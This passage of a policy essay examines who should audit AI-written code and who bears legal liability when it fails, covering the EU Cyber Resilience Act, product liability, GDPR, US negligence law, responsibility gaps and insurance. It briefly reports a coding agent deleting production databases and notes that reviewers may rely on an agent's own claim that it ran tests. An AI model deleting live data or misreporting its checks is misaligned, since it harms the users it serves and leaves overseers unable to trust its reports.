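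Gujarat also had two advantages that a pool for AI-written code would lack. The regulator knew which plants existed, whereas nobody has a list of developers who publish AI-written code. The regulator could also shut a plant or cut off its electricity, and Duflo and colleagues think the dirtiest plants cleaned up most because it saved its harshest penalties for them. An honest report about the clinic's library would have changed little if nobody could withdraw the release or persuade the company to stop using it.

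### When the manufacturer's employees do the certifying

The people with the best access to the Boeing 737 MAX's design worked for Boeing. Two of these airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees. These authorised representatives acted on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. In its final report, published in September 2020, the US House transportation committee found several instances in which representatives had failed to pass important safety information to the FAA. Some had raised concerns inside Boeing but not with the FAA. The committee also found that Boeing had not told the FAA about a simulator test in which one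 of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic.

Delegation was only one cause of the crashes, and there are good reasons to delegate. A regulator rarely knows a product as well as its manufacturer does, and the FAA has delegated work to industry for decades. In December 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve individual representatives, and created penalties for managers who interfere with their work.

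Software companies may soon face the same choice. If a law required audits of AI-written code, the cheapest way to comply would be to let each company's own engineers, or the maker of its coding agent, certify the code. They would know the code best, but they would need a protected way to report to an outsider with enough expertise to understand the report. When a company lets Copilot approve code from another GitHub product, it has no such reporting channel and no outside regulator with the expertise to understand a report.

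### Doubts about security compliance reports

The software industry already relies on outside audits of companies' security. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on whether a company has suitable security controls and, in the fuller version, whether those controls worked over a period. Chio, who runs Coverbase, describes these reports as the main signal of trust for businesses that buy software.

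In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, a startup that helps companies prepare for these audits, of producing false evidence, writing the auditors' conclusions for them and sending clients to firms that signed without checking (Deepdelver, *Delve*, 2026). Delve had told Inc. in January that it had more than 1,000 customers. It denies the accusations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that what critics call pre-filled evidence was only standard templates.

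The allegations remain unproven, but the profession has acknowledged a wider problem. In Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, Carl Mayes of the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, says some firms rely too heavily on outside platforms and don't apply the judgement AICPA standards require. The AICPA warns of audits that have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients. Since May it has told the accountants who inspect other firms' work that looking at one SOC 2 audit is often not enough. When they see warning signs, such as an unrealistically short timetable, they may compare about five.

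This could catch an auditor who copies the same report for every client, but it would be less effective against one who asks an AI model to write a different false report each time. The colleges in Gujarat went back to the plants and took new measurements, and code auditors should likewise rerun the tests.

An honest auditor can also be deceived. According to Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Indicts Former Senior Manager of Federal Contractor* (2026), US prosecutors charged a former manager at a government contractor in December 2025 with falsely claiming that required security controls were in place and hiding deficiencies from an audit. These are only allegations, but they show why auditors should, whenever they can, get code and logs directly from the system that holds them instead of accepting copies from the developer.

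### Is a new body needed?

One can reasonably argue that the existing organisations are enough. Security firms have the skills, AI tools make searching for flaws cheaper, and a new inspectorate would compete for the same few experts. On this view, the company that sold the booking product should have checked the library, since it earned money from the product and knew the product would hold patients' records. If volunteers had to submit to audits, some might stop publishing, and the public would lose sound, useful software.

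This argument is right about who can do the technical work and about not putting the burden on volunteers, but it is too optimistic about how much checking companies will do. In a UK government study cited by ICAEW, fewer than a third of medium and large organisations formally assessed their suppliers. Companies probably check free libraries even less often, because there is no supplier to send a questionnaire to. If 500 companies use the same library, each has to repeat the same audit or hope that another has done it.

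Adding more auditors would not stop clients from choosing lenient ones. Gujarat had certified auditors and a regulator with strong powers, but almost a third of the audits still contained a false pass. The experiment kept the same audit firms and changed how they got their work.

A small office could do this for software without employing auditors of its own. It would choose which code to audit, hold the money, assign the firms and order the re-checks. An existing cyber agency or foundation could run it. In the clinic case, it might have worked like this:

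1. The office learns from hosting sites and manufacturers which libraries are in products that handle health records, and selects some of them at random.
2. It assigns a qualified firm that has no recent business with the library's maintainer or the companies that use it.
3. The firm tests the library and at least one product built on it, because the fault may lie in how they fit together. It reports which versions it examined and what it left out.
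4. The office sends one audit in five to a second firm, without telling the first which ones.
5. If the code fails, the maintainer gets time to repair it before the report becomes public. After that, the hosting site shows the result beside the release, and customers or their insurers can refuse to accept the failed version.

This would still miss a lot. A library that few products use would have little chance of being selected, and a manufacturer might refuse the firm access to its product. The office would also need a law or an agreement to have any authority over a hosting site. For the huge number of small apps, app-building platforms could more realistically run automatic tests on everything, and the office could check a sample of the apps that passed.

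### Who would pay?

A freelancer who gives code away should not have to pay for its audit. The code brings in no income, and a fee would encourage people to publish somewhere without audits.

The companies that sell products built on the code have a much better reason to pay. If 500 companies split the cost of a $25,000 audit of one library, a price within the range for smart contract audits, each would pay $50. But any one of them could refuse and still read the published report, so voluntary contributions would probably fall short. Hosting sites and the makers of coding agents could contribute too, since they profit from the growing volume of code and can collect a small charge from many customers.

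If the office ordered 2,000 audits a year at $25,000 each and repeated a fifth of them at the same price, the audits would cost $60 million a year, plus the cost of running the office. Spread over five million paid subscriptions to coding agents, the $60 million would come to $12 a year each. The numbers of audits and subscriptions are invented to give a rough idea of the total, and 2,000 audits would cover only a tiny share of published software.

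Public money could also pay for audits. The Commission plans an Open Source Maintenance Instrument in the EU's next long-term budget, to support the security and upkeep of open-source software. Repairs need funding too, because a volunteer who receives a list of 20 flaws and no help may be worse off than before. Every audit could come with a grant for the maintainer's time.

A common pool keeps the developer from buying a favourable report, but large contributors could still put pressure on the office. If one maker of coding agents supplied half the money, the office might hesitate to select code written by that company's agent. A compulsory charge set by a formula would weaken this pressure, because the company could not withdraw it as it could a donation. The office should also publish how it selects code, how it assigns firms and what the re-checks find, so that outsiders can see whether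 any company's code gets easier treatment.

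## Who is responsible in law and contract today when the code fails?

A coding agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. When its code causes harm, legal responsibility falls mainly on whoever sold or operated the software. The person who asked for the code and the company that supplied the agent usually bear much less.

### What users of coding agents agree to

Developers have to accept the provider's terms before they can use a coding agent. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 documents from nine providers. The usual arrangement is that users receive whatever rights the provider has in the output and take responsibility for checking it. The details vary:

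| Provider | What the terms provide |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The user owns the output and must evaluate it, with human review where appropriate |
| Anthropic | The user receives the company's rights in the output and uses the service at their own risk; the company's total liability stops at $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater |
| GitHub Copilot | The user must make sure that suggestions break no law and infringe nobody's rights |
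| Cursor | The user must defend and compensate the company over unauthorised use, legal violations or content they submit |
| JetBrains | The user must compensate the company for claims about their inputs and outputs |
| Replit | The user must cover any loss their use causes the company, which accepts no liability for accuracy |

The last three providers ask for an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses. OpenAI indemnifies its enterprise customers against some claims about output, but a customer who disabled or ignored the relevant safety features loses that protection, and beta services are excluded.

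Suppose the freelancer in the clinic case used Claude and had paid Anthropic $240 during the period that the liability clause counts. If the freelancer had to pay damages and tried to recover them from Anthropic, Anthropic would owe at most $240, unless a court refused to enforce the cap.

Treude's evidence is stronger for some providers than for others. The only document from Amazon is a 2023 service-level agreement, and Treude quotes nothing from it. Some of the other documents are consumer terms, and a large company may have negotiated better ones. Treude last checked the documents on 12 February 2026. Farrag and Saber found the same general pattern in documents from August, so the pattern seems to have lasted. Individual caps and indemnities may have changed, so a developer who depends on one should read the current terms.

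This arrangement is defensible because the provider can't know that a short lookup function will end up protecting patients' records, while the user chooses the task and decides what to publish. But Treude argues that the terms suit a tool that suggests code to a closely involved programmer better than an agent that makes many changes on its own. The terms treat whatever the agent does as the user's own act. Anthropic's terms cover "Actions", which include manipulating software, but don't reduce the user's responsibility for them. The provider is also better placed than any single user to fix a mistake that its model makes in thousands of projects.

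OpenAI's terms bear on the dispute over AI tags because they bar users from claiming that a person produced output when a person did not. A contributor who told the kernel's maintainers that a patch written by an OpenAI agent was handwritten would breach those terms as well as mislead the maintainers. But only OpenAI could enforce that term, and leaving out a tag isn't necessarily a false claim.

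### Other contracts between the developer and the patient

The provider's terms cover only the provider and its direct customer. Most open-source licences supply code "as is", without any warranty, so the company that used the library in the clinic's software probably has no contract claim against the library's maintainer. The company will also try to limit what it owes the clinic. Kemper (2025) writes in *When the Vibes Are Off* that security is an important part of software development contracts, but that vendors often try to escape liability for flawed products.

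If the breach cost the clinic €200,000 and its contract capped the company's liability at one year's fees of €6,000, the clinic would bear the other €194,000. These figures are invented, but such caps are common. A large hospital might negotiate a higher cap, while a small clinic will often have to accept the standard contract.

Patients signed none of these contracts, so the caps don't bind them, but they also can't sue for breach of contract. They have to base their claims on legislation or the general law of negligence.

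### Manufacturers, stewards and contributors in the EU

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), adopted in October 2024, puts most duties on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. A company that sells a product under its own name is therefore the manufacturer even if an AI agent built all of it.

| Role under the CRA | Main duties |
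|---|---|
| Manufacturer supplying software as part of a business, even free of charge | Meet the security requirements, handle vulnerabilities for at least five years in most cases, report attacks |
| Open-source steward: an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use | Keep a written security policy, cooperate with authorities, report some attacks and incidents |
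| Individual who publishes free software without making money from it | None |
| Contributor to a project that someone else controls | None |
| Site that only hosts open-source code | None merely for hosting it |

An individual can't be a steward, because the CRA reserves that role for legal persons such as companies and foundations. The clinic's volunteer maintainer therefore falls outside both regulated roles unless he or she starts making money from the library.

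The Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026 clarified what counts as making money. Charging for the software counts, and so does requiring users to hand over personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. According to Orrick's summary, a donation link does not show an intention to profit even if the donations exceed the costs, unless people in practice have to donate to get the software. This is more lenient than the CRA's introductory text, which treats donations above the cost of the software as a possible sign of commercial activity. In March, before the guidance was published, BCLP's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's obligations* (2026) stated that such donations would bring developers under the law.

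The guidance also says that merely offering separate paid support doesn't place free software on the market. This should reassure maintainers who sell support contracts, as a few do at curl, although much could depend on what the contracts include. A company that offers both a free and a paid version of its open-source software is the manufacturer of the paid version and has a steward's duties for the free one. An individual who does the same has no duties for the free version.

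These answers are not final. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance is not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. National authorities will probably follow the guidance until the Court rules.

### The duty to check components

A manufacturer can't avoid responsibility by pointing to free code that someone else wrote. The CRA requires due diligence when a manufacturer builds outside components into a product, including components that volunteers give away. The law's introductory text lists four possible checks and expects one or more of them, depending on the risk. For the clinic's library, they would have gone like this:

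| Check | Likely result before the breach |
|---|---|
| Does the component have a CE marking, the maker's declaration that it meets EU rules? | No, since the law doesn't cover the library |
| Does it receive regular security updates? | Yes |
| Is it free of vulnerabilities listed in public databases? | Yes, because nobody had reported the flaw |
| Does it pass additional security tests? | Only if nobody tests one patient's access to another's record |

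The company could have made the second and third checks in minutes and found nothing wrong. For a product that holds patient records, an authority might well say that the company should also have run security tests, but the law doesn't specify which ones or how many.

Even careful checking of the library would not have been enough, because the CRA's security requirements, including protection from unauthorised access, apply to the whole product. A booking product that gives patients each other's records very probably fails that requirement, whichever component caused the failure. So the dispute in the clinic case over whether the library or the product should have checked permission matters little here, because the company is the manufacturer and its product should have had a check somewhere.

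Once the company finds the flaw, it has to repair its product and tell the library's maintainer. If it has written a fix, it must share the code. This is one of the few legal duties that could help a volunteer maintainer, who would otherwise have to find and repair the flaw alone.

### Reporting attacks, and the fines

The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must notify a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. If the booking company became aware of the attack at 9 a.m. on a Monday, it would have to meet these deadlines:

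1. An early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday.
2. A fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday, describing the product, the flaw and any measures taken.
3. A final report no later than 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

The company must also inform the affected users. For severe incidents, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into a product, the first two deadlines stay the same, and the final report is due within a month of the second notification. These duties cover products sold before the rest of the CRA takes effect, and Lewis Silkin notes that they continue after a product's support period ends.

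The reporting period starts when an initial assessment gives the manufacturer reasonable certainty about the attack. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the official reporting platform opened without a field for when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability. An auditor checking whether a company had reported on time would have to ask for the company's investigation log.

The security requirements take effect on 11 December 2027. A product already on the market by then has to meet them only if the manufacturer later modifies it substantially, for example by adding a feature that creates a new way to attack it. A security fix normally doesn't count as a substantial modification. Companies that use AI agents to add features every week may make such a modification sooner than they expect.

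Authorities can fine a manufacturer up to €15 million, or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, for breaking the security requirements or the reporting duties. They must take the company's size into account, and they can't fine small manufacturers for missing the 24-hour deadline.

The legislators probably meant to exempt stewards from all fines under the CRA, but lawyers can disagree because of how the exemption is worded. It covers "any infringement" by a steward, but only for the fines in certain numbered paragraphs, and the paragraph on missed reports is not among them. This supports BCLP's view that stewards who fail to report can receive the same fines as manufacturers. However, the same sentence is supposed to excuse small manufacturers from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, and those fines are also in the omitted paragraph. On BCLP's reading, the small manufacturers'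 exemption would have no effect, so the omission is more probably a numbering mistake.

A fine punishes the manufacturer but doesn't compensate anyone. The CRA does let consumer organisations bring collective actions against businesses that break its rules, which could help if there are many patients and each has lost little.

### Can a vibe-coded product comply?

Bristows' *Does the Cyber Resilience Act outlaw AI vibe-coding?* concludes that a vibe-coded product is unlikely to meet the CRA's requirements, although the Act does not ban vibe coding or require a person to read the code. The law firm's best example is an agent that adds an outside library because the user's request was broad. If nobody notices the library, nobody performs due diligence on it or lists it among the product's components, and the manufacturer has broken the law even if the library is harmless. Bristows sees no such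 conflict where developers review what the agent does.

In *Bad vibes for vibe coding?*, Kemper expects the law to have less effect in practice. Most manufacturers will assess their own products, and agents can write the required documents, so authorities may see nothing wrong until somebody is harmed. Kemper therefore thinks the main remedy will be liability for damage, not inspection.

Bristows is right about what the law requires, and Kemper is probably right that a careless manufacturer could go unnoticed for a long time. The required documents are still useful after a failure. If the booking company's file described a permission check that did not exist, it would help show that the company had certified its product without inspecting it.

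### Compensation for defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation. Its main principle, as the CRA's introductory text describes it, is strict liability, which means a manufacturer must pay for damage caused by an unsafe product even if the manufacturer was not at fault. Lawyers disputed whether software counted as a product under the previous directive, from 1985. The new one expressly includes software, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Manufacturers can't use a contract to exclude or limit what they owe an injured person.

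The directive does not cover free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. But a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. The company, rather than the freelancer, would therefore be liable for defects in the freelancer's function.

The directive also makes some cases easier to prove. A claimant normally has to show a defect, damage and a causal link between them. This is difficult when only the manufacturer can see how the software works, so a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, so a breach of the CRA could help a claimant. Where technical complexity makes proof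 excessively difficult, showing that a defect or a causal link is likely can be enough. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Most of the clinic's patients would get nothing under the directive, because it does not cover a loss of privacy by itself. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that is not used professionally. Copying a record does not destroy or corrupt it. If the lookup function had instead shown a nurse the wrong record, and a patient had become seriously ill from the wrong medicine, that patient could have claimed against the company without proving carelessness.

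The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. Products marketed earlier stay under the old rules. A claimant generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company, so if a country passes its law late, claimants there might have to use the old rules for a while. Courts must still interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as they can.

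Data protection law suits the clinic's patients better. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss when an organisation breaks the rules on handling their data. In 2023 the Court of Justice accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage, and it held that the organisation in charge of the data, here the clinic, must prove that its security was adequate. If the company stores the records for the clinic, it has its own security duties and may be liable too. The freelancer and the maintainer never handled the patients' data, so these rules don't apply to them.

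### The United States

The US has no general law on the security of software products. Kemper describes a mixture of industry-specific rules, contracts and lawsuits over damage. Health privacy law, for example, covers most clinics and the companies that handle records for them, and the federal health department can fine those that break it. But patients cannot sue under it, so they generally have to rely on state law, often by claiming negligence.

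In a negligence claim, a patient would have to show that:

1. the defendant owed the patient a duty of care;
2. the defendant failed to take reasonable care;
3. this failure caused the harm;
4. the harm is of a kind that the law compensates.

A duty of care would be hard to establish against the freelancer, because a court might doubt that someone who gives away a general-purpose function owes one to the patients of every business that later uses it. It is easier to establish against the company, because the company sold a product meant for patient records. Published security guidance, such as OWASP's requirements on access control, could help show what reasonable care would have involved.

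Claims over data breaches often fail at the last step. Many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, on the theory that people should protect themselves by contract. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that a risk of future harm alone does not entitle someone to sue for damages in federal court, so a patient whose data was stolen has a much stronger case after losing money to an identity thief.

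The clinic would first look to its contract with the company. As in Europe, the contract may limit damages or disclaim warranties. US courts usually enforce such terms between businesses, with exceptions such as fraud.

The federal government can demand more from its own suppliers. From 2022 it required them to attest that they followed secure development practices based on NIST's framework. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement and left each agency to decide what to ask for, which can still include an attestation.

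A supplier that makes false statements about security can owe the government money even if no attack occurs. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover up to three times its losses from a supplier that knowingly deceives it to get paid, and a whistleblower who brings the case receives a share. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with software vulnerabilities while claiming to meet security standards. The government alleged that the company's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into the systems. The settlement did not establish that the allegations were true.

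This is a useful precedent for audits because a signed statement gives prosecutors a specific claim to check. An executive who signs a statement that "a person reviews every change" when agents merge code unread would be taking a real risk. But the law only protects public money, so it would not help a private clinic whose supplier made the same false statement.

Kemper's articles and the law firms' analyses of the CRA mention no court ruling on harm caused by AI-written code, but they don't survey court decisions, so such a ruling may exist. Many software disputes end in private settlements, which set no precedent. For now, lawyers have to argue from cases about ordinary software, in which someone on the defendant's side usually understood the code.

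### The clinic case, party by party

In the EU, whether the CRA applies depends on how the company delivers the booking product. If the clinic installs it, the company is a manufacturer under the CRA. If patients use a company app that depends on the company's server, the CRA also covers the server's software. But if patients only visit a website that the company runs, the CRA probably doesn't apply, because websites are not themselves products, according to the guidance quoted by Lewis Silkin.

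Another EU law, NIS2, sets security duties for cloud services, but generally only for medium-sized and larger companies (roughly 50 or more employees). A ten-person company that offers the booking product through a website could therefore fall outside both laws, even if its product had the same missing permission check and held the same patient records. The GDPR would still apply.

Assuming that everyone is in the EU and that the new rules are fully in force, the parties stand as follows:

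| Party | Where a claim or penalty could come from | What protects the party |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancer | A negligence claim under national law | Exempt from the CRA and the Product Liability Directive; never held the data |
| Maintainer | A negligence claim under national law | The same exemptions, as an individual who gives the library away |
| Code-hosting site | Very little | Hosting alone brings no duties under the CRA |
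| Agent's provider | A contract claim by the freelancer | The liability cap; no contract with the clinic or its patients |
| Company | The clinic's contract claim, CRA fines, and GDPR claims if it stores the records | The contract's cap; the CRA's gap for websites |
| Clinic | Patients' GDPR claims and a fine from the data protection authority | Proof that it was in no way responsible for the breach |

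The freelancer and the maintainer face almost no liability. A negligence claim against either is possible in theory, but a claimant would have to prove fault and a duty to strangers, and then collect damages from a private person. There are good reasons for their exemptions, since few people would give software away if every user could sue them. But the person who requested the function has almost no legal reason to ask who would be allowed to call it, even though that person could have asked most easily.

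The provider is in a different position because it earns money from the agent. A patient could argue that the agent was a defective product. Under the Product Liability Directive, this would fail for most of the clinic's patients because the directive doesn't cover the kind of harm they suffered. A patient who was physically injured would still have to show that the agent's mistake contributed to the injury, which also depended on decisions by the freelancer, the maintainer and the company. It would also be hard to say what safety people are entitled to expect from an agent when the provider tells users in its terms to check the agent's work.

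The clinic is the most exposed to claims from its patients, though it had the least chance of finding the flaw. It can try to pass the cost on to the company, but its success depends mostly on a contract that it may not have been able to negotiate. In the US, the order of exposure would be similar but the legal pressure weaker, because the company would face no general product-security law and many patients would struggle to show a loss that a court would compensate.

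All of this assumes that a company sold the product. *An AI Vibe Coding Horror Story* (Brunner, 2026) describes a medical practice that used a coding agent to build its own patient management system, imported its patient data and put the system on the internet. An EU practice that did this would not be a manufacturer under the CRA, because it would not be supplying the software to anyone else. It would have no vendor to sue and, under an ordinary user's terms, little hope of recovering anything from the agent's provider. Its patients could still claim compensation from it under the GDPR, but the practice or its insurer would have to pay.

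## How could responsibility be assigned when a contribution fails the standard?

After a failure, people may want an explanation, a repair, compensation or a penalty, and one person need not be responsible for all four. The freelancer in the clinic case is the best person to explain why the lookup function had no permission check, but could hardly compensate thousands of patients. The proposals below are easier to judge if we consider these demands separately.

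### Why blame is hard to place

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, restate them, with Nissenbaum as one of the co-authors:

- Many hands: so many people contribute to a system that none of them clearly caused the harm.
- Bugs: developers treat errors as a natural hazard that nobody could have prevented.
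- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine and stop looking for a person.
- Ownership without liability: companies own software but disclaim responsibility for it in their terms.

Nissenbaum argues that people deserve blame if they caused harm through a faulty action. The clinic's breach would not have happened without the freelancer, the maintainer and the company, so all of them helped cause it. It is harder to say whose conduct was faulty, because each had some reason to expect another to check permission. But several people can be careless at once, and good records make it easier to tell who was. Blaming the agent would not help. Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which causes the injury without intending it.

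In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that sometimes nobody is at fault, because people answer for a machine only as far as they control it. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, we hold its owner responsible, and if it explodes, we hold the manufacturer responsible. But suppose an elevator that learns from its building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and the building's owner didn't choose it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

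Coding agents fit this argument only partly. Neither the provider nor the freelancer could have predicted the exact text of the lookup function. But the elevator acts as soon as it decides, while an agent's code can wait in a pull request until someone reads, tests or rejects it. The gap is wider when an agent acts directly on a live system. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted production databases at PocketOS Software in April 2026. Even then, it makes sense to ask who gave the agent access.

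People can also make the opposite mistake and blame someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor, and early news reports blamed human error. But no instrument directly showed them the water level in the steam generator, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with clogged filters. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but it was a mistake to blame only them.

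Cursor's users could be in this position, since the terms that Farrag and Saber collected make them responsible for evaluating code that the product can approve by itself. A user who set a risk limit months ago could take the blame for a change they never saw.

### Approval without understanding

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, explain how reviewers end up in this position. A person has authority over a decision if their approval makes it binding. They have capacity if they can work out, in the time available, what the change does and how it might fail. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both:

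Vacuum(*D*) ⇔ Occurred(*D*) ∧ ∀*E*: ¬(Authority(*E*, *D*) ∧ Capacity(*E*, *D*))

A reviewer who has six hours a day and needs 30 minutes to understand each change can review 12 a day. If agents produce 60, the reviewer has six minutes for each. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that beyond some point reviewers stop judging the code altogether and approve whatever passes the automatic tests. When something fails, the reviewer cites the test results, but those results may rest on the agent's own report that it ran the tests.

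Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding tests makes this worse, because a reviewer who sees more passing tests has less reason to open the code. They offer no data for this, and tests that reject bad changes early would leave a reviewer with fewer changes to read. But they are right on the narrower point that more tests can improve the code without anyone coming to understand it.

They also omit that a reviewer can refuse, so approving unread code is a choice. A volunteer maintainer can leave a pull request in the queue. An employee whose manager expects 60 approvals a day has much less freedom, so more of the responsibility belongs to the manager. In *Vibe Coding and the Next Silent Cyber Risk*, an article for insurance actuaries, Charpentier (2026) suggests a good test, which is whether the person who clicked "accept" had the time, competence, authority and tools to challenge the output.

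Attaching a name to every decision would not be enough to assign responsibility fairly. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a review system in which only people can merge code and each AI finding stays linked to the person who authorised its use. An auditor would then know whom to question, but that person might be blamed for a failure they had little control over.

Romanchuk and Bondar see three options: slow the agents to a pace that people can follow, make someone responsible for a batch of changes or a whole system, or let software make the decisions and treat the results as the organisation's liability. A company could reasonably choose the second, since someone responsible for a whole system can set rules and check samples without reading every change. A freelancer has no organisation to take over responsibility, so somebody else must either share it or accept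 that no one will take it over.

### Should the submitter answer for everything?

*Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (2025) calls it "unequivocal" that scientists are responsible for errors in the AI-written code behind their published results. The kernel's sign-off rule likewise makes a person take full responsibility. Holding the submitter responsible is simple, because nobody has to work out which lines the agent wrote. It also places responsibility on the person who had the last chance to withhold the code.

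As a rule about compensation, it would be harsh and would achieve little. A freelancer who gave away a few lines of code could owe money to every patient of every business that used the code. Most freelancers couldn't pay, so the patients would still go uncompensated.

Others might hide their use of AI. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examined developers' instructions for coding agents and found that some developers tell the agent to remove signs of AI involvement. Developers also involved people mainly before the agent acts, rather than afterwards. A submitter who approved a plan and never looked at the result would be answering for code that their own procedure didn't require them to check.

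The rule works much better for the other demands, because a submitter can explain a change, help repair it and lose the right to merge more. Only people who deceive others should have to pay damages, for example by signing a statement that they tested who could call a function when they had not.

### The company that ships the product

Even if the company behind the booking product had been careful, strict liability would make it pay for the patients' losses, whereas under a negligence rule the patients would bear them.

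*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) favours strict liability because it would stop companies from using an agent's apparent reasoning as an excuse. It would place responsibility entirely on the people who configure the agent. That rule does little to settle who is responsible in the clinic case, because the provider set the agent's general behaviour and the freelancer gave it instructions, while the company that sold the booking product configured nothing. It is usually much easier to find out who sold a product than who configured every agent behind it.

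A ten-person company can test whether its own product gives patient A the record of patient B, even though it can't reasonably be expected to inspect hundreds of libraries. Bankruptcy is harder to deal with, since one breach could cost more than a small company owns. Many countries solve the same problem for drivers by requiring insurance, and the law could also require it of companies whose products hold sensitive data.

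### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply?

Treude found that the providers' terms leave most of the risk with users. Users might check the code less if they expected the provider to pay for failures, but only the provider can change how the agent behaves for everyone.

A principle associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi helps divide responsibility. It holds that liability should rest on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, because that person then has a reason to prevent it.

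Imagine first that one user tells an agent to switch off the login for a test and then publishes the app without switching it back on. In a second case, the agent leaves out permission checks unless someone asks for them, and the same flaw appears in 10,000 applications. The costs here are invented:

- A user spends $40 checking one application.
- A seller spends $400 testing one product with hostile requests.
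- The provider spends $50,000 changing a default, or $2 for each of a million requests to look for unusual instructions.
- A flawed application has a 1% chance of a breach that costs $50,000, so the expected loss is $500.

| | One user's instruction | The same default in 10,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| Users check | $40 | $400,000 |
| Sellers test | $400 | $4 million |
| The provider prevents it | $2 million | $50,000 |
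| Expected loss if nobody acts | $500 | $5 million |

The user should answer for the login, and the provider for the default. At these prices, the provider is the cheaper choice once the default affects more than 1,250 applications ($50,000 / $40). The real threshold would probably be lower, because the table assumes that every user's check works. If half the users missed the flaw, users would spend $400,000 and still face an expected loss of $2.5 million.

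If the terms leave all the losses with users, the provider can save $50,000 while its customers lose $5 million. The provider might still fix the default to protect its reputation, but only if customers can tell that their separate breaches have the same cause.

To test whether an agent left out a permission check by default or because it was instructed to, an auditor could give the same version of the agent the same request 100 times, without mentioning permission. If the agent left out the check in 70 runs, the omission would look like a default. If it did so in only two, the provider would have a good defence. The provider would need to keep old versions available and, with the user's consent, hand over the session record. An agent's later explanation of its own conduct would be poor evidence, and *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* recommends relying only on records that the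 surrounding system made at the time.

The lookup function is a difficult case because it would be unreasonable to make the provider pay whenever an agent follows the custom of leaving permission checks to the calling program. But the agent could easily ask who may call the function or write a warning beside it. A provider whose agent regularly did neither should share the liability.

### Licences for developers

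Sharma (2025), in *AI’s Hippocratic Oath*, proposes treating AI engineers more like doctors. They would need a licence, standard training and proof of competence, and would have to follow technical and ethical rules written by the profession. Basic errors in a life-or-death system would count as malpractice, and engineers who made them could lose their livelihoods.

Sharma's licensing proposal concerns people who build commercial AI products. Extending it to everyone who publishes software with a coding agent would outlaw hobbyists and be nearly impossible to enforce. A licence also wouldn't give anyone more time to read code, and professions that police themselves can be slow to punish their members.

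The idea is more promising for employees. Sharma argues that companies sometimes tell engineers not to build better systems. A reviewer ordered to approve 60 changes a day could refuse more easily if complying might end their career.

We could keep that benefit by licensing the people who approve code instead of the people who write it. Anyone could write and publish code, but a business would need a licensed person's approval before using new code to control access to patient records. Building rules often similarly let people put up their own shelves but require an engineer to approve the plans for a tower. Approvers would still need enough time to check the code, so the licensing body could limit how many approvals one person gives in a week.

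### Insurers as supervisors

An insurer can refuse cover, charge more or set conditions without waiting for a new law. Charpentier suggests that insurers ask:

- which coding agents the company allows, and for which functions
- whether it keeps prompts, model versions, changes and approvals
- whether someone other than the person who prompted the tool reviews high-risk code
- whether it could reconstruct the path from prompt to release after a loss

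An internal prototype might need few controls, while code for logins or payments would need documented review and scanning.

An insurer loses money if its checks are too lenient, unlike an auditor paid by the client. Some insurers want to do more than ask clients questions. *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that the startup Harbor raised $10 million to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. But an insurer also saves money by refusing claims, so someone independent should settle disputes about whether the client met the policy's conditions.

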